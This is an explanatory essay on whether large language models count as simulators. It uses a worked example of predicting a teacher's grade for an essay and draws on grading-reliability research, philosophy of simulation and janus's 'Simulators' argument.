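# Are large language models simulators? The example of predicting a teacher's grade for an essay

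## Asking a language model what grade a teacher will give

A large language model is a neural network that predicts how a text will continue. Developers train it on an enormous amount of human writing, and with enough training it can answer questions, write essays and imitate people. Social scientists now use these models as stand-ins for survey respondents and participants in psychology experiments. They often call this simulation, and some AI researchers call the model itself a simulator. Others object to the word because nobody has written down how the imitated person thinks, and because a program can reach the right answer without going through anything like the process a person would use.

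Essay grading is a convenient test case for the disagreement. Someone gives a language model an essay and a short description of a teacher, and asks what grade the teacher will give. The answer is a single letter, which keeps the arithmetic simple, and education researchers have more than a century of data on how teachers grade.

### How a language model produces text

Language models read and generate text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most common English words take one token each, but words in other languages often take more. For example, the textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) counts 27 tokens in a 12-word German title.

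Given some text, the model computes a probability distribution over every token that could come next, with the probabilities adding up to 1. In the textbook's example, the text so far is "so long and thanks for", and the most likely next words are "all" at 0.44 and "the" at 0.33. To generate text, the computer draws one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling. It then adds that token to the text and computes the probabilities again. After "so long and thanks for all", the probability of "the" is 0.77. Each new token depends on all the text before it, including the tokens the model has already generated. Software can also take the most probable token each time instead of drawing at random, which is called greedy decoding.

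A prompt is the text a user supplies. Questions work as prompts because answers tend to follow questions in the training text. If a user enters "Who wrote *The Origin of Species*?" followed by "A:", "Charles" is a probable next token, and "Darwin" is a probable one after it.

Jurafsky and Martin divide the training of a modern language model into four stages. In the first, pretraining, the network predicts each token in a vast collection of text, and an algorithm adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the correct token more probable. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. In the next three stages, developers train the model on instructions paired with good responses, on choices between better and worse responses, and on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. Models that have gone through these later stages, including all the familiar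 chat assistants, are called post-trained models.

### The grading prompt

Here is a prompt for the case at hand, with an invented teacher and an invented essay.

> Mr. Pruitt has taught tenth-grade English for nineteen years. He wants a clear thesis and evidence for every claim, and he seldom gives an A. Below is an essay from his class, followed by his grade.
>
> Essay: Schools should start at nine. Students who sleep more do better, and everyone knows that teenagers are tired. Last year I fell asleep in chemistry twice. Some people say the buses would be a problem, but this can be solved. In conclusion, a later start would help everybody.
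>
> Grade:

The next token should be a letter. Suppose that a language model gives the five letters these probabilities, which are invented for illustration:

| Grade | A | B | C | D | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| Grade points | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The average on the 4-point scale is

4 × 0.10 + 3 × 0.45 + 2 × 0.30 + 1 × 0.12 + 0 × 0.03 = 2.47

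or just under halfway from a C to a B. The most probable grade is a B. Yet a bet on B would lose more often than it won, if the probabilities are right, because the other four letters together hold 0.55.

Someone who needs one letter will take the B, but the average is more useful for comparing essays, since two essays can share B as their most probable grade while one has an average much closer to a C. Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, tested this choice on a related task. They had language models judge pairs of chatbot responses and checked the verdicts against human preferences. Averaging over the model's probabilities did better than taking the most probable judgement in 92 of 120 cases. When GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, scored each response separately and without explanation, averaging raised accuracy on one benchmark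 from 84% to 88% by using the information in the less probable scores.

### Three ways of asking

The table above comes from *reading off* the probabilities. The researcher ends the prompt at "Grade:" and looks at the model's probabilities for what comes next, without generating any text. *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans* (Aher, Arriaga and Kalai, 2023) uses this technique to rerun classic experiments with language models in place of people. In one of its prompts, Ms. Olson has to judge whether a sentence is grammatical, and the prompt ends just before her answer.

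Some of the probability always goes to tokens that are not valid answers, such as the first word of a remark about the essay. Aher and colleagues correct for this by dividing:

p(grade) = probability of that grade after the prompt ÷ total probability of all permitted grades

If the five letters together hold 0.90 and B holds 0.405, the corrected figure for B is 0.405 ÷ 0.90 = 0.45. This is also the share of Bs that one would count after sampling endlessly many completions and discarding the invalid ones. (A grade such as B+ may take two tokens. The probability of the token B then covers B, B+ and B− together.)

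Another way is to put the comments before the grade. The last line of the prompt becomes "Mr. Pruitt's comments:", and the model generates a paragraph in the teacher's voice, followed by the grade. In one run, the paragraph may include the objection that a nap in chemistry proves nothing about school hours, which makes a C likely. A higher grade becomes more likely if another run produces praise for the plain opening sentence. To get a distribution, one has to run the prompt many times and count how often each grade appears.

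A small calculation with invented numbers shows how the result can differ from reading off. Say that 40% of runs produce friendly comments, after which a B has probability 0.80, and 60% produce critical comments, after which a B has probability 0.10. The overall probability of a B is then

0.40 × 0.80 + 0.60 × 0.10 = 0.38

and not 0.45. Neither figure is a miscalculation. The two prompts are different texts, and a letter directly under an essay occurs in different sorts of documents from a letter under a paragraph of comments. Nothing in the way a language model works forces the two predictions to agree.

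Writing comments first also narrows the distribution of grades within a run, because few scores fit any given explanation. Wang and colleagues put scores on a scale from 0 to 1 and measured the spread of GPT-4o's probabilities by their standard deviation. On one benchmark, it averaged 0.103 when the model gave the score immediately and 0.039 when it wrote a brief explanation first. They generated only one explanation per judgement, by greedy decoding, so the 0.039 doesn't include how much scores vary between possible explanations. Someone who asks once for comments and a grade, and sees a high probability on C, likewise can't tell how much the grade would vary with different comments.

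Most users of a chat assistant would instead ask directly what grade Mr. Pruitt would give the essay. The model then generates an assistant's answer about the teacher rather than continuing the teacher's own record. The answer might be "probably a B−" with some reasons, or a percentage for each letter grade if the user requests one.

### Why post-training changes the answer

*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) separates two tasks that resemble the last two methods. In emulation, the model answers as one individual after another, and the researcher adds up the answers. In estimation, the model states the distribution for the whole group. The paper compares three base models with their post-trained versions on 59 questions about economic opinions from an American survey. The table gives the average distance between the model's distribution and the real one, measured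 as the share of probability that one would have to move to make them match, so lower is better.

| Model | Emulation, base | Emulation, post-trained | Estimation, base | Estimation, post-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263 | 0.458 | 0.236 | 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248 | 0.372 | 0.278 | 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274 | 0.427 | 0.223 | 0.185 |

Post-training made the models much worse at answering as individuals (emulation) and, in two of the three pairs, better at stating the overall distribution (estimation). At emulation, though, the base models did only about as well as giving every answer option an equal share, which would have scored 0.271. They clearly beat that baseline on a second measure, which counts a near miss on an ordered scale as a smaller error. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was tested only on estimation, scored 0.142.

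Emulation works poorly with post-trained models because they repeat themselves. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, instructed GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30%. It answered A in all 200 trials, though when asked to describe the distribution, it gave 70 and 30. They also had it answer opinion questions in the role of various people, 50 times for each combination of person and question. In 57% of the combinations, all 50 answers were identical. In one family of models whose developers have released every training stage, the distance from the requested distribution grew at each stage, from 0.236 for the base model to 0.442 at the end. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026) similarly reports that post-trained models match human behaviour less closely, across model families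 and sizes.

In Mr. Pruitt's case, a post-trained model could therefore put nearly all its probability on B after "Grade:" but give percentages close to the spread in the table of grades when a user asks for them. The two methods may even favour different grades. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) asked three post-trained models to predict opinion in particular countries. On 37% of the questions, the most probable answer by token probabilities was not the answer with the highest stated percentage. The two methods were about equally good at finding a country's most common answer, but the stated percentages better matched the spread of opinion. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025), which concerns people who label texts, repeated sampling was better at predicting the majority's label, while stated percentages again captured disagreement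 better. The best way to ask therefore depends on whether one wants the most likely grade or the whole range.

These experiments used survey questions and labelling tasks, so applying their results to essays is an inference. It is hard to check on the strongest models because, as Grief-Albert and colleagues note, their developers do not release the base versions.

### Teachers disagree too

Scoring the three methods is difficult because the essay has several plausible grades rather than one correct grade. The description of Mr. Pruitt fits many possible teachers, who would grade the essay differently, and any one of them might grade it differently next month.

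The classic evidence on the first point is from 1912, when Daniel Starch and Edward Elliott sent the same two English papers to 200 high schools and analysed 142 replies. *Grading Systems*, an encyclopedia article, reports marks from 64 to 98 out of 100 on one paper and from 50 to 97 on the other. *Reliability of Grading High School Work in English* (Brimi, 2011) gives slightly different ranges of 37 and 44 points. The student's own teacher had passed the second paper with a 75, but 22 of the outside teachers failed it.

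A range depends only on the highest and lowest marks, so it exaggerates the usual disagreement between markers. *A Century of Grading Research* (Brookhart, Guskey and colleagues, 2016) lists the probable errors for the two papers as 4.0 and 4.8 points, so about half of the marks were within that distance of the centre. A difference of five points is still enough to move many essays across a grade boundary.

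Brimi repeated the exercise almost a century later under conditions that should have favoured agreement. The teachers all worked in one American school district and had all trained in the same marking scheme, with two full days of instruction and several shorter sessions. Seventy-three of them marked one student's essay on a 100-point scale. The marks ran from 50 to 96, with a mean of 81.2 and a standard deviation of 9.6. On the district's letter scale they came out like this:

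| Grade | A | B | C | D | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers | 10 | 18 | 30 | 9 | 6 |
| Share | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.12 | 0.08 |

The bottom row has the same form as a language model's distribution over the next token. This row is the right answer for a typical teacher in that district, and any single letter would leave out most of the distribution. The essay may have widened the spread, since it argued for banning abortion and Brimi concedes that the teachers' own views could have affected their marks. The teachers also didn't know the student's level or what the class had read. Many marks were exactly on a grade boundary, including eight at 75, the lowest C, so some teachers may have chosen a letter first and then a number to match.

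Not every study found such disorder. Brookhart and colleagues cite three early ones that reported less variation, among them a 1930 study in which 25 English teachers each marked 25 exams. The typical teacher's marks had a correlation of 0.917 with the average marks, where 1 would be perfect agreement on the papers' relative standing. Teachers can agree well about which essay is better and still differ in severity, that is, in how low they mark on average compared with other graders of the same work. Even among trained raters using a six-point scale, exact agreement occurs only about half the time, according to FutureEd's *Can Artificial Intelligence Grade Student Essays?*

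A description like Mr. Pruitt's conveys a teacher's strictness most easily, but strictness may not be the trait that matters most. In 1913 Starch had ten instructors mark ten freshman English exams and divided the variation in their marks by cause. Differences in the teachers' general standards contributed 1.0 point of probable error. Differences in the weight they placed on content, form and other elements contributed 2.1, and their inability to tell apart papers of nearly equal merit contributed 2.2. The study was tiny, but if its proportions are roughly right, telling a language model exactly how strict Mr. Pruitt is would still leave most of the uncertainty about his grade.

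Some of that uncertainty remains even for a particular teacher with a long record. Brookhart and colleagues describe a 1925 study by Hulten in which 30 English teachers marked five compositions and marked them again two months later. One composition in five changed from pass to fail or from fail to pass. In 1930, Eells had 61 teachers re-mark history and geography answers after eleven weeks and estimated the reliability of their marks at between 0.25 and 0.51, where 1 means complete consistency.

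The 0.45 probability of a B therefore reflects two kinds of uncertainty, and we can't tell from the number alone how much comes from each. One is about which sort of teacher the description fits, which more facts about Mr. Pruitt would reduce. The other is about what grade he will give this essay on a given evening, which more facts may not reduce.

Suppose Mr. Pruitt reads the essay and gives it a B, and that over a few hundred essays he gives each letter grade about as often as the model's probabilities implied. Nobody told the model what order he reads in, what he notices, or how he weighs a clear thesis against a missing source. Has the model simulated the teacher, or only guessed the grade?

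## What makes something a simulation

Philosophers of science have proposed several definitions of simulation. *The World as a Process* (Hartmann, 1996) says that a simulation "imitates one process by another process". A process here is anything whose state changes over time, and the state is everything that the simulation records about its target at one moment. A cardboard model of a bridge represents the bridge but doesn't simulate it, because nothing in the model changes.

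Simulations in this sense don't need a computer. In the 1950s, the US Army Corps of Engineers built a working scale model of San Francisco Bay. Pumps moved water through the model to imitate the tides and rivers, and engineers used it to study how construction projects would affect the real bay. Grüne-Yanoff and Weirich (2010) count it among their main examples in *The Philosophy and Epistemology of Simulation*.

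A few years before Hartmann, the philosopher Paul Humphreys had defined computer simulation as any use of a computer to explore a mathematical model that nobody can solve by deriving an exact formula. Hartmann objected that this leaves out change over time, and that people run simulations even when a formula exists, for instance to watch the result on a screen. R. I. G. Hughes objected to Hartmann's own definition because some simulations imitate a system's structure, not how it changes. In 2004 Humphreys revised his definition to meet both objections. The new version requires a computing device that solves a model through a process in time, and the model must correctly represent the target's behaviour or its structure.

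In an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science*, Eric Winsberg objected that the word "correctly" makes simulation a "success term". By that definition, a storm forecast that turned out wrong was never a simulation. Winsberg preferred to say that people believe or hope that one system behaves enough like the other to teach them about it. Ramón Alvarado, who revised the entry with Winsberg in 2026, reaches a similar result by treating simulations as instruments. A simulation can fail at its job and still be a simulation, just as a broken thermometer is still a thermometer. Whether a language model simulates Mr. Pruitt is therefore a separate question from whether it predicts his grade correctly, since it could simulate him badly or get the grade right without simulating him.

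People also use the word "simulation" more or less strictly. In the strict use, a simulation has a transition rule, which turns one state into the next. Winsberg describes a program that takes the state of a system at time t and calculates the state at t+1, then uses that to calculate the state at t+2, and so on. The resulting sequence of states is a rollout. In the broad use, a simulation is any model that someone runs to learn about its target. In *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models*, the linguist Milička (2024) calls a language model's predictions simulations and thinks this should not be controversial, because people build models to simulate things.

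In the broad sense, anyone who runs a language model to find out what Mr. Pruitt will do has run a simulation of him. The strict sense is harder to satisfy. Its clearest cases are explicit simulations, whose makers wrote down the states and transition rules so that anyone can inspect them.

### A falling ball

Suppose someone drops a ball from a height of 20 metres and we ignore the air. The state consists of two numbers, the ball's height and its speed. Gravity adds about 10 metres per second to the speed every second. If the simulation moves forward half a second at a time, the transition rule is

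new height = old height − old speed × 0.5

new speed = old speed + 10 × 0.5

The rule starts from a height of 20 and a speed of 0 and computes each later row of the table from the row above it. The last column gives the true height for comparison.

| Time (s) | Speed (m/s) | Simulated height (m) | True height (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 20 | 18.75 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 17.5 | 15 |
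| 1.5 | 15 | 12.5 | 8.75 |
| 2.0 | 20 | 5 | 0 |

The simulated ball falls behind because the rule treats the speed as constant during each half second, while a real ball speeds up continuously. The real ball lands after 2 seconds and the simulated one after 2.25. Smaller steps reduce the error. With steps of a tenth of a second, the simulated ball lands at 2.05 seconds, and with steps of a hundredth, it lands at 2.005.

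The true heights come from a formula, height = 20 − 5 × time². Anyone can find the height at 1.5 seconds by putting 1.5 into the formula, without working out where the ball was before. The formula is the analytic solution of the same model, and Grüne-Yanoff and Weirich contrast it with the long list of numbers that a simulation produces. It is exact and makes it easy to see how the ball will behave in every case. But only simple models have such formulas, so scientists who study storms or the formation of galaxies have to calculate step by step.

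The rule also works for cases that nobody has observed. On the Moon, gravity adds only about 1.6 metres per second to the ball's speed every second. If we change the 10 to 1.6 and run the simulation again with small steps, the ball lands after about 5 seconds, which matches the formula.

### A toy grader

Physics gives us the rule for the ball, but we have no comparable theory of how a teacher gets from an essay to a grade. Social scientists often face this problem, and one of their solutions is agent-based simulation. They write simple rules for many individuals and let the overall outcome arise from how those individuals interact.

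The economist Thomas Schelling published a famous example in 1971. His individuals belong to two groups and live on the squares of a chessboard. Each one stays if at least a certain share of its neighbours belong to its own group, and otherwise moves to a free square. No rule requires segregation, but Schelling found that the board became fully segregated even when the individuals only mildly preferred neighbours of their own group.

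We can write rules like this for Mr. Pruitt. The numbers below are invented, and the essay is the five-sentence one about school hours.

- Severity: he starts each essay at 100 points minus his severity, which is 5.
- Tiredness: it is 0 at the start of the evening and rises by 0.2 with every sentence he reads.
- Errors noticed: every fault in an essay has a visibility from 1 to 10. He notices a fault if its visibility is higher than his tiredness, and he takes off 7 points for each fault he notices.

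The essay's first sentence states a clear thesis and has no fault. The second appeals to what "everyone knows" (visibility 8), the third uses a nap in chemistry as evidence (6), the fourth claims without explanation that the bus problem "can be solved" (4), and the fifth says a later start would help everybody (3). Suppose Mr. Pruitt has already read three essays of the same length, so his tiredness is 3.0 when he begins.

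| Sentence | Tiredness | Visibility of fault | Noticed? | Mark so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | no fault | – | 95 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 8 | yes | 88 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 6 | yes | 81 |
| 4 | 3.6 | 4 | yes | 74 |
| 5 | 3.8 | 3 | no | 74 |

The final mark is 74, which is a C if a C runs from 70 to 79. The state at each moment consists of the teacher's place in the essay, his tiredness and the mark so far. We can see from any row why the mark changed or stayed the same.

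We can also change something and run it again. If Mr. Pruitt's severity were 0, the mark would be 79. If the essay were third in the pile, he would be fresh enough to notice the last fault, and the mark would drop to 67, a D. If it were fifth, he would miss the last two faults and give it 81, a B.

Strictly speaking, one grader is too few for an agent-based simulation, so let's give him two colleagues with severities of 1 and 0. After every batch of essays the three compare marks, and each moves halfway towards the group's average severity, which is 2. Their severities go from 5, 1 and 0 to 3.5, 1.5 and 1, and after another meeting to 2.75, 1.75 and 1.5. The gap between the harshest and the mildest halves each time, although no rule mentions the gap. (Some researchers now replace such rules with a language model that decides what each individual does.)

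The toy grader also shows that a simulation can be completely open to inspection and still be wrong. By the ninth essay of the evening, Mr. Pruitt's tiredness has passed 8, so he would notice none of the faults and give this essay 95, an A. No real teacher grades like that. The rule that causes the error is easy to find, but finding a better one would require evidence about how tired teachers grade.

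### Getting the result without the steps

Another way to predict Mr. Pruitt's marks is to collect a few hundred essays that he has already marked, count some features of each one, and fit an equation to the results. This is a regression. Here is an invented one:

mark = 70 + 0.8 × number of sentences + 4 × number of sources cited − 2 × number of spelling mistakes

The essay on school hours has five sentences, no sources and no spelling mistakes, so the regression predicts a mark of 70 + 4 = 74. The toy grader also gave it 74, but the regression doesn't represent anyone reading the essay, getting tired or noticing a fault. It is a surrogate model, which is a model fitted to the inputs and outputs of a process to predict its results without reproducing its steps.

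Scientists also use surrogates inside simulations, often because the full calculation would take too long. The revised Stanford Encyclopedia entry discusses neural networks that stand in for cloud processes in climate models, since the clouds are too small for the model to calculate directly. The philosopher Suzanne Kawamleh, who studied several cases, doubts that these networks are as reliable as models built on physical causes.

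A surrogate is a simulation in the broad sense, because people run it to learn about its target. In the strict sense, the regression is not a simulation, because it has no state that moves forward. Winsberg and Alvarado describe machine learning and computer simulation as quite distinct, because simulations mostly start from established theory and known causes, while machine learning is often used when the causes are unknown. They also say that, viewed abstractly enough, both aim to predict the possible states of a system.

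A rule can meet the strict definition of a simulation whether people wrote it or a computer learned it from data. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, adopts Fei-Fei Li's distinction between a renderer, which produces images of what an observer would see, and a simulator, which represents how the state of the world changes, including when someone intervenes in it. The team counts a learned weather model as a simulator because it repeatedly computes the atmosphere's next state from its current one. The regression does not meet the definition because it goes from essay to mark in a single step. This would be true even if Mr. Pruitt had written the equation himself.

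Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026) use a stricter definition in *From Generation to Simulation*. They require a simulator to report its state in a structured form, stay consistent over time and be statistically reproducible. They compared learned "world models", most of which generate video of an environment, with traditional simulators such as physics engines and driving simulators. Of the 163 systems they examined, only 6 let users look up the state of individual objects or physical quantities while the system was running. They also argue that the systems sample from patterns in their training data instead of calculating what would physically happen.

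Requiring a readable state seems too strict as part of the definition, though it makes sense for engineers, who have to find out why a simulated car crashed. The water in the San Francisco Bay model had a state whether or not anyone had put a gauge in it. A learned model that keeps a hidden state and updates it over time is still a simulation on Hartmann's definition, though it is hard to check.

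Random sampling doesn't turn a surrogate into a simulation either. To estimate π, a computer can scatter random points over a square with a circle inside it and count how many land in the circle. Scientists call this a Monte Carlo simulation, but Grüne-Yanoff and Weirich argue that such methods are only another way to calculate a quantity and don't imitate the system under study. Claus Beisbart and John Norton allow an exception when the target is itself a random process and the program imitates how it unfolds. Drawing a hundred grades at random from a table of probabilities for Mr. Pruitt wouldn't meet that condition, because it wouldn't imitate how he marks essays.

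Some people would reserve "simulation" for loose imitations and call detailed ones "emulation". This fits how computer engineers speak, since an emulator of an old games console reproduces the machine closely enough to run its original games. But statisticians who work with climate models use "emulator" for nearly the opposite, a fast surrogate that approximates a slow simulation. Grief-Albert and colleagues use "emulation" differently again, to mean answering as individuals, whatever happens inside the language model. Readers therefore can't tell from the word alone which parts of the process an imitation reproduces, unless the speaker specifies them.

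### Putting oneself in the teacher's place

Philosophers of mind use "simulation" in a different sense. Suppose that Ms. Ortega, another teacher, wants to guess what grade Mr. Pruitt will give the essay. She could reason from what she knows about teachers, for example that strict ones who ask for evidence mark down essays without any. Or she could simulate him by imagining that she has his standards, reading the essay in that frame of mind and seeing what grade she feels inclined to give.

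The view that people understand one another in the first way, by applying an unspoken theory of psychology, is called "theory-theory". Robert Gordon and Jane Heal each published a paper against it in 1986 and proposed that people mainly use the second way. Alvin Goldman became an influential defender of their view, which philosophers call simulation theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) gives the example of a chess player who wants to predict an opponent's move. The player imagines having the opponent's beliefs and goals, decides on a move, and expects the opponent to make it. The player needs little general knowledge about how people decide, because they use their own decision-making instead.

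It's hard to say exactly when one mental state simulates another. Resemblance isn't enough. If picturing a banana resembles seeing one, then seeing one also resembles picturing one, but nobody would say that seeing simulates picturing. Goldman therefore added that resembling the other state must be one of the simulating state's functions.

Susan Hurley thought this was still not enough. Someone could picture the banana by reasoning from a detailed theory of how vision works. The picture would resemble the experience, and be supposed to, but it would come entirely from theory. Hurley concluded that simulation means reuse, so the same mechanism must do both the seeing and the picturing. Goldman replied that someone who pictures the Golden Gate Bridge reuses that mechanism without simulating another person's view of a banana. The encyclopedia entry combines the two conditions. Heal would leave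 mechanisms out of the definition, because a separate mechanism that followed exactly the same principles might also count as simulation.

Some evidence supports reuse. Brain-damaged patients who fail to notice the left half of what is in front of them also leave out the left half of scenes they imagine. A shared mechanism would explain why the two abilities fail together.

A philosopher of science would call the toy grader a simulation because it updates a state according to a rule. By Hurley's definition it is theory, because it works from written information about grading rather than reusing anyone's ability to grade. People who say that a language model simulates Mr. Pruitt could mean that it keeps track of his changing state, or that it predicts his grade using the same abilities it would use to judge the essay itself. Evidence for one claim may not support the other.

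### When people and machines don't simulate

Some psychologists think people predict physical events by running something like the ball example in their heads. These psychologists compare the mind to a physics engine, the software that calculates how objects move in a video game. In one experiment, Peter Battaglia, Jessica Hamrick and Joshua Tenenbaum showed people towers of blocks and asked whether the towers would fall. The answers fitted a model that ran Newtonian simulations with small random errors in the positions of the blocks.

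Davis and Marcus (2015), in *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Cognitive Models*, accept that people sometimes simulate but argue that simulation makes up only a small part of physical reasoning. If you put some objects in a box, close the lid and shake it, you know that they are still inside. A simulation would have to follow every collision, while the rule that things stay in closed containers gives the answer at once. You also know that an eel will remain in a closed tank even if you don't know how eels swim.

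Sometimes a shortcut predicts better than a simulation. When a baseball pitcher throws, an onlooker can't measure the ball's speed and angle precisely enough to calculate that it will arrive near the batter. Davis and Marcus point out that the onlooker does better by relying on how accurate the pitcher usually is. Similarly, someone who knows that Mr. Pruitt seldom gives an A can predict that this essay won't get one, without imagining how he reads it.

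Correct answers can't show which method a person used. Davis and Marcus give the example of a weight that swings on a string until someone cuts it. A physics engine and a formula predict the same path, so a person who gets it right could have used either. They criticise recent studies for relying almost entirely on people's answers and praise older ones that also measured how people reached them. Daniel Schwartz and John Black, for example, asked in 1996 whether marks on two interlocking gears would meet when the gears turned. When people pictured the gears turning, they took longer to answer the further the gears had to turn, but the angle made little difference when they compared distances along the rims instead.

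Timing also showed that people used a shortcut in a study where they watched a ball bounce around a table and guessed which of two targets it would reach first. Their guesses mostly fitted a simulation. But when the table's layout meant the ball had to reach one target before the other, people knew the answer much earlier than the simulation predicted.

Errors can also be evidence of whether people are simulating. People are good at placing a bucket to catch the falling weight, but many of the same people draw its path badly wrong. If they ran one accurate simulation for both tasks, they should do about equally well at both. Davis and Marcus conclude that people have several strategies and choose between them depending on the problem.

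Similar limits apply to machines. In *The Scope and Limits of Simulation in Automated Reasoning*, Davis and Marcus use "simulation" to mean calculating a system's complete trajectory step by step. They argue that it works best when the task is prediction, the information is complete, a reasonably good theory is available, and the scales of time and space aren't extreme. Guessing Mr. Pruitt's grade is a prediction, and an evening of marking involves no extreme scales. But the prompt contains very little information about him, and nobody has a good theory of how he marks. Under these conditions, people tend to rely on rules and track records instead, and a language model might have learned to do the same.

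### Four tests

The definitions and disputes above suggest four tests for anything people call a simulation. The list is this reference's own summary, and none of the philosophers proposed these tests as a set.

- Outcome match: does it produce the results that the target would produce?
- State: does it keep track of the target's condition as the process goes on?
- Steps: does it reach the result through stages that correspond to the target's own?
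- Response to change: if some fact about the target were different, would the result change as the target's would?

Outcome match is part of what Humphreys meant by "correctly". State and steps come from Hartmann's definition and from Winsberg's account of how a program moves from t to t+1. The engineers needed response to change from the San Francisco Bay model, and the Shanghai team include it in their definition of a simulator. The table applies the tests to the three examples.

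| Test | Falling ball | Toy grader | Regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome match | Yes, to within 0.005 seconds with small steps | Unknown, and surely wrong late in the evening | Yes, if it fits well and the essay is like the earlier ones |
| State | Height and speed | Place in the essay, tiredness, mark so far | None |
| Steps | Yes, each row matches a moment of the fall | It has steps, but a real teacher may not follow them | None |
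| Response to change | Yes, for example with the Moon's gravity | It responds, but only as well as its invented rules allow | Only to changes in its three features, and not always correctly |

If the essay moves from fourth to fifth in the pile, the regression still predicts 74, because it has no information about the order. If the student adds five empty sentences, the prediction rises to 78, because longer essays got higher marks in the past. Perhaps that was because stronger students wrote more. But Mr. Pruitt might well take points off for the padding.

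Passing one test doesn't guarantee passing another. The toy grader has a state and steps but may predict real grades badly. The exact formula for the ball comes from the right theory, so it gives the right answer on Earth and on the Moon, but it doesn't go through any steps. Whether something is a simulation in the strict sense depends on its state and steps. We use outcome match and response to change to judge how far to trust the result. Someone who wants to know this essay's grade needs only a good outcome match, while a student who wonders whether another source would earn her a B needs the right response to change.

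Anyone can find the state and the rule in the ball and toy grader examples by reading them. If a language model keeps a state for Mr. Pruitt or has a rule for how he marks, researchers have to run experiments on the model to find it.

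## The argument that language models are simulators, and the replies

The best-known argument for calling language models simulators treats the text itself as the state, so it doesn't depend on finding anything inside the network. The pseudonymous writer janus made this argument in *Simulators*, an essay posted on the AI forum LessWrong in September 2022, about three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

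At the time, people who thought about the risks of advanced AI usually divided it into agents that pursue goals, oracles that answer questions truthfully, and tools that do one job. janus had spent many hours with GPT-3, OpenAI's base model from 2020, and thought it didn't fit any of these categories. It could plan a crime as a smuggler and then make the plan fail if that was a more likely story. It would give a false answer to a question if that was the likely continuation. janus proposed "simulator" as the missing category.

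### From predicting a token to running a rule

The argument goes roughly like this:

1. Training rewards a model for matching the probabilities of the text it learns from.
2. A model that predicts the next token can also generate text, because each token it produces can go into the next prompt.
3. Repeating this moves a text forward by a learned rule, as a simulation moves a state forward.
4. The model therefore stands to the characters in its text as the laws of physics stand to the things in the world.

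The claim about training rests on how the penalty works. For each token, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose that in documents like our grading prompt, a B follows six times in ten and a C four times in ten. A model that gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 has an average penalty of

−(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4) = 0.67

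Suppose teachers give an essay one grade 60% of the time and another grade 40% of the time. A model that assigns these grades probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has an average log loss of 0.98, and one that assigns 0.5 to each has a loss of 0.69. The model gets the lowest possible loss, 0.67, by matching the true frequencies. janus calls this training objective the "simulation objective". It rewards realism, so if careless teachers often give good essays a C, the model gets the lowest loss by predicting a C as often as they do.

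The regression from the last section can't take its own output as input, because a grade isn't an essay. A language model can, because it outputs a token of text, which can be added to the prompt. In janus's example sentence, "The answer is a question", the word "is" serves first as the correct answer to the prompt "The answer" and then as part of the prompt for the next word.

The rule that moves the text forward consists of the network and the sampling. Nardo (2023), in *Remarks 1–18 on GPT (compressed)*, calls the network alone "Static GPT" and the whole repeating process "Dynamic GPT", and warns against confusing them. The state is also limited in size, because a model can read only a certain number of tokens at once. In the process Nardo describes, once the text reaches that limit, the oldest token is dropped for each new one added. If the description of Mr. Pruitt is at the top of a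 long enough document, it will drop out of the state, and later grades will come from whatever sort of teacher the remaining text suggests.

### The simulator and the characters

When GPT-3 got a test question wrong, people said GPT-3 didn't know the answer. janus replies that when a student fails an exam, nobody says the laws of physics got the questions wrong. Another student may pass the same exam under the same laws, so the knowledge belongs to the students.

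In this argument, the model is the simulator, and Mr. Pruitt, the teacher in the text, is a simulacrum. The same model can generate a strict teacher who dislikes an essay in one document and a generous teacher who praises it in another, so it makes little sense to ask whose opinion is the model's own. janus adds that a predictor can simulate characters with any goals and any degree of competence up to its own. A more capable model should therefore predict a bad grader's marks more accurately.

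The analogy has limits, some of which janus points out. The falling ball's height and speed were enough to apply the rule, but a prompt is only partial evidence about a situation, and three facts about Mr. Pruitt leave almost everything about him unspecified. The exam comparison also fits language models less well than people. The laws of physics contain no course material, but the network has to supply the knowledge of how English teachers mark, because the description of Mr. Pruitt doesn't include it.

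Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, describe the same distinction in terms of acting. A chatbot plays a part, and words like "believes" and "wants" apply to the part. But they think the comparison is misleading in one respect, because an actor usually studies a definite character in advance, while a language model works more like an improviser. At every point, many characters are consistent with the text so far, and each new sentence rules some out. Following janus, they call this set of possible characters a superposition of simulacra.

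They illustrate it with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object and then guesses by asking yes-or-no questions. Finally the user gives up, and the chatbot names an object that fits all its answers. If the user has the software generate that last reply again, it will sometimes name a different object that fits just as well. A person who had really chosen an object at the start would name the same one each time. (The difference disappears if the chatbot first writes its choice in notes that the user can't see, because the choice is then part of the text.)

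Mr. Pruitt's history should work the same way. If the document reaches the words "The last essay he marked got a", one run may continue with a C and another with a B, and the rest of each run then has to fit the grade already in its text.

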